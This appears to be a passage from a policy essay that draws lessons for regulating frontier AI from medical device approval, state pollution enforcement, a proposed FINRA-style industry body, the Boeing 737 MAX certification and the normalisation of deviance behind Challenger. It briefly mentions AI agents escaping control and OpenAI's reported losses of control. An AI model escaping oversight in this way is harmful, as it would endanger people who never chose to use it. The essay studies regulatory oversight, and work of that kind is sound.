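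Fewer bodies requalified than manufacturers needed, so a queue formed. In 2023 the EU gave the makers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules. The devices in Hwang's study all predate the reform. A similar study of later devices could show whether decentralised checking works better under stricter rules, which would be more useful for AI policy than another comparison with the FDA.

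### States that went beyond federal clean-air rules

American air pollution policy is a partial exception to the pattern of lenient local enforcement that the bank study might suggest. Federal law sets minimum standards, and states run most of the programmes that apply them. If states compete for factories by going easy on pollution, we would expect them to do no more than the minimum. The political scientist Matthew Potoski surveyed state clean-air programmes and reported in 2001 that a substantial number exceeded the federal standards. States strengthened their programmes in response to what citizens wanted, and he found no sign that economic pressure weakened them.

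Many other states can't follow their example. In a survey for the National Association of Clean Air Agencies' *Stringency Report 2014* (2014), 53 percent of the state agencies that replied could not go beyond federal requirements, or could do so only in special circumstances. Woods (2021) found in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom* that economic competition helped to spread the state laws that impose such limits, mainly competition with neighbouring states and with others that attract similar businesses.

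Enforcement is harder to observe than standards, and the evidence on it has changed. In a race to the bottom, a state would relax enforcement when its rivals are more lenient but would not tighten it when they are stricter. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in state enforcement from 1985 to 2000 and found that states did react to one another, but not in this way. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, later examined 35 years of enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules and found the pattern.

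Potoski and the later studies can both be right, because a state can adopt an ambitious clean-air programme and then inspect fewer factories. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that state legislatures are not racing to weaken their AI laws, since no state has yet brought a public case under its frontier AI law. States also have a federal minimum to build on for air pollution, but not for AI.

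### What carries over to AI

Unlike bank examiners, who shared a rating scale and had seen many banks fail, AI evaluators have no agreed scale, and the worst outcomes they worry about have never happened. If two evaluators disagree about a model, one may be more lenient, or they may have tested different things. That ambiguity would make the inconsistency that Agarwal and colleagues found in bank supervision much harder to detect in AI evaluation.

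The small number of companies is another obstacle. A researcher would need about 130 rating changes to tell a 62 to 38 split in downgrades from an even one with reasonable confidence. If the six companies in the White House Accord each had two audits a year, collecting that many would take about 11 years, even if every audit changed a rating. Assigning auditors by a fixed rotation would still be sensible without a way to measure its effect, because it would stop developers from choosing friendly auditors.

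The finding about local economies is harder to apply to AI. If AI followed the pattern in banking, California would be the lenient regulator, because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Yet California has passed binding rules and sued OpenAI, while the federal government's broadest safety measure is a voluntary accord. The federal government may resemble a state banking department in this case, because it fears losing the AI industry to China much as a state fears losing jobs. An enforcer's distance from the people who would bear the economic cost of strict enforcement may matter more than whether it is central. If so, the European Commission might be stricter with OpenAI than with Mistral, which is French.

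The findings on confusion are probably the ones that carry over best to AI. Training and experience mattered for bank examiners, but having more examiners didn't measurably help, and officials are much less familiar with AI than with lending. Europe's AI Office might therefore gain more from 50 people who have trained large models than from 160 who haven't.

Experience with medical devices gives reason for caution about both fast approval and long reviews. A 36-month review would outlast several generations of AI models, and a developer may change a model within weeks of its approval. Monitoring after release is therefore important, but it can't replace testing when the harm would be irreversible, or when anyone can download the model and keep it. Cautious buyers also offer less protection with AI than with medical devices. A surgeon who doubts a heart valve can wait for trial results, but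 an escaped AI agent can attack people who never chose to use it.

### Self-regulation under a government supervisor

*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) recommends regulating frontier AI developers through a structure from finance that combines an industry enforcer with a public authority. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that every American brokerage firm must join. It writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can change them. Thomas argues that if every frontier developer had to join a similar body, none would lose ground by investing in safety, and that Congress could exempt their cooperation from antitrust law.

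The idea spread quickly. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published his own version on 14 July 2026, and that three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing another. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called Hassabis's plan thoughtful, and even David Sacks saw merit in it. The companies that would have to obey the rule may support it because they want a common standard, or because they expect to write a lenient one.

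Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, sets out safeguards against the gentle version:

- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats.
- Examiners would check models that developers use only internally as well as those they release.
- The money would come from a charge on companies that supply computing power, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its fees.
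- The supervising agency could demand a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's answer was inadequate.

With one compulsory body, developers could not shop for a regulator as Countrywide did, but a mistake or a favour by its rule-makers would affect the whole industry. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whereas Thomas expects perhaps a dozen for AI. He argues that a small group would be easier to watch, and that some developer would always want its rivals examined closely. The second argument is plausible for a rule that hurts one company more than another, but less so for a rule that burdens them all about equally, such as a minimum testing period, which every member might prefer to keep short.

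The deadline is supposed to prevent this, but it is a credible threat only if the supervisor could write a good rule itself, which would require some top AI engineers. Thomas favours industry rule-making partly because government agencies struggle to hire people with that expertise, and he suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for what a top AI engineer costs.

Finance also suggests that the balance between the two bodies may not last. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gaps in self-regulation led Congress in 1975 to give the SEC more power to change the industry's rules and enforce the law directly. In AI, developers might write most of the rules at first, and a federal agency might take over that role after a few failures.

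## The Boeing 737 MAX: a single regulator that delegated its checks

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the kind of power that many people want an AI regulator to have. No company can sell a new American airliner until the agency has certified its design. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two flights.

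The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails and records.

### From a rival's aircraft to two crashes

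In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to use up to 15 percent less fuel. A month later the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, and that the right answer was probably an entirely new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. By August 2011 Boeing had decided to modify the 737 after all. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

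The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which can cause a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a control surface on the tail. MCAS used readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

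Boeing also wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. A conspicuous new system could have put that goal at risk.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing did not share the result, and no rule required it to |
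| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "greater certification and training impact" | It heard about MCAS, but mostly as a modification |
| March 2016 | Managers let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, up from 0.6. Hours later Boeing asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual | The official who agreed did not know about the redesign |
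| 2016 | An employee doing official checks raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated activation | The employee did not pass them on |

Boeing disputes part of this account. It says it told regulators about the expanded MCAS many times, and that FAA staff saw it working during test flights.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157. Maintenance also contributed to the Lion Air crash. The sensor was refurbished, and when it failed on the previous flight, the crew did not record how they regained control.

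Boeing's change of plan in 2011 is better evidence that competitive pressure affects safety practice than most of what is available on AI, because it shows what the company intended before and after a rival threatened its sales. Competitive pressure made shortcuts attractive, but it doesn't fully explain the use of a single sensor, because Boeing still had some choice about which shortcuts to take. It had already built a version of MCAS for a military tanker that used at least two sensors, activated only once at a time and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls. Airbus was also competing for the same customers with new engines on an old design, and the A320neo had no comparable pair of crashes.

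### What the FAA handed over

The FAA has delegated some of its checks to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The agency was supposed to review new or safety-critical features itself, and at first it kept the approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated those approvals to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before it certified the aircraft.

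The Boeing employees who did this work had to represent the FAA while Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents reported "undue pressure". Some FAA engineers also faced pressure from their managers. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own experts, for example over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables.

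An international panel of aviation authorities found that information about MCAS had reached "disconnected groups" within the certification process, so few people could see what the whole system did. Everyone involved worked for or on behalf of the FAA, yet the agency had a problem that people usually associate with dispersed enforcement.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Enforcing the process more strictly would not have been enough, because the process itself let important information stay inside Boeing.

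### How well the repair has worked

On 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, a law required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions it had agreed to let manufacturers perform, unless it found a safety reason not to. Congress removed that requirement in December 2020, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. By then the FAA had approved changes to the 737 MAX's design and pilot training and ended the plane's 20-month grounding.

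The 2020 act keeps delegation but limits it. According to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*, the FAA may no longer delegate the review of key safety design features. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021) explains that the act also makes it unlawful for a manufacturer to unduly pressure employees who do delegated work. The FAA must assign advisers to these employees and audit each manufacturer's unit at least every seven years.

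In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had made its delegated staff more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs. Two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations were still open in June 2026, including one to update the rule on how the FAA certifies changes to older designs.

A month before the panel reported, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place, and that weak FAA oversight had contributed to the accident. The accident shows that ending delegation is not a complete remedy. The FAA itself had issued the final certificate for every new MAX since 2019, but an official who checks a finished cabin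 can't see whether bolts are missing behind the wall. The accident doesn't test the new limits on delegating design reviews, because the fault was in manufacturing.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the two alternating weekly. This resembles the rotation of bank examiners and could produce similar evidence. If the aircraft Boeing certified turned out to have more faults than those the FAA certified, delegation would be a likely reason.

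### Why larger penalties may not be enough

In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle several FAA enforcement cases, roughly what it later earned on a single MAX. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the MAX crashes at nearly $19 billion, and it later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in criminal penalties and compensation, according to the Department of Transportation OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021).

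A potential loss of that size should deter a company that expects it, but it will have little effect on the decisions of managers who sincerely believe their product is safe, because they will put the chance of a disaster close to zero.

In her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people come to hold such a belief. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. On 27 January 1986 engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against launching the next morning, because cold weather could make the seals fail. Managers overruled them, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

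Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. The people who approved the launch were competent and thought it was safe, so the explanation differs from the usual one, in which managers knowingly trade safety for money. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, draw four mechanisms from Vaughan's work and from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's:

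- Production pressure: people who want to delay have to prove that going ahead is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe.
- False assurance from past success: people treat the absence of a disaster as proof of safety.
- Structural secrecy: the division of work keeps warnings from those who could act on them, even if nobody hides anything.
- Loss of independent oversight: regulators come to trust and depend on the companies they supervise.

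The MAX fits the last two mechanisms well, but it is a less clear case of normalised deviance than Challenger. MCAS had no long record of alarming but harmless failures in service for people to get used to. The plan to describe MCAS as a minor addition also looks more like a cost calculation, although the committee's staff could not determine whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone.

### The four mechanisms at AI companies

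Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms now operate at frontier developers. Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster after release, the company takes this as evidence that both the model and the tests are sound. Safety staff may find problems but lack the authority to stop a release. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety frameworks, much as Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft.

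Self-enforcement is well documented, but the claim that the burden of proof has shifted to those who urge caution has weaker support. For that claim, the paper cites general works on AI races, including the model by Armstrong and colleagues, none of which studies release decisions inside a company.

False assurance is easier to examine, because the strength of the evidence from a short safety record can be calculated. The shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every launch had carried a 12 percent risk of disaster, 24 successes in a row would have happened about 5 percent of the time. Ten AI releases without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence, because that record would have about the same chance of occurring if each release carried a 26 percent risk. A good record is some evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling the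 inference from past success logically invalid. But it is weak evidence about rare disasters, and weaker still when each model is more capable than the last.

OpenAI's records of the 80 or so losses of control it reported to California might show whether normalisation has happened there, which can't be judged from the number alone. If staff noted that nobody had been hurt and carried on as before, the incidents would closely resemble the damaged O-rings, whereas investigating each one and tightening precautions would show that staff were learning.

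### How far the analogy holds

Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases, which also include Three Mile Island, because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and investigators did so because the cases ended badly. If 500 organisations showed all four mechanisms and three of them had a disaster, someone who studied only those three would find the mechanisms every time and miss the 497 organisations that had them without a disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

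Aviation suggests that delegating safety checks usually doesn't lead to disaster. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, yet American airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018. That record comes mostly from designs with many years of service, so it is less reassuring about new designs, which matters for AI because developers release new models often.

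Deviance also requires a norm to deviate from. NASA had engineering requirements for its seals, but AI companies have little experience with which to judge which of their promises matter, so a company that drops a test may be correcting a mistake. Barkett and colleagues worry that whatever the industry does will become the standard by default. That is plausible, but it would be a failure to develop good norms rather than a drift away from them.

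One proposed way to tell drift from learning is to look at when companies revise their frameworks. Revisions should follow new safety findings if companies are learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are drifting. The test is worth running, but it needs a careful baseline because rivals release models so often. If major releases came at random and averaged one every three weeks, about half of all revisions would fall within a week before or after a release by chance.

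### One source of information

The MAX case is strong evidence that central enforcement is not enough on its own. The FAA had nationwide authority, specialist staff and the power to refuse approval, but it relied on Boeing to tell it what was new and what had gone wrong in tests. A regulator can become dependent on a company that controls its information, just as Europe's notified bodies depend on manufacturers for their fees.

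The European aviation agency also approved the MAX before the crashes, but this second review didn't solve the problem. Boeing's staff had planned to give the agency the same description of MCAS. Two agencies that read the same system card for an AI model would be in much the same position.

Having several regulators became useful after the Ethiopian crash, when they had evidence that did not come from Boeing. China, the European Union and Canada all grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. In December 2018, the FAA's own staff had already estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

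An AI regulator would have the same problem, but worse, because companies hold much of the expertise and nearly all of the evidence about unreleased models. It could depend on them less by requiring them to report alarming test results without being asked. Such a rule might have alerted the FAA to the 10-second simulator test. The regulator would also need to hear from employees directly. The amended U.S. Code prohibits the FAA and manufacturers from stopping delegated staff from talking to the agency, whereas Apollo Research's evaluators can't talk as freely to OpenAI's employees.
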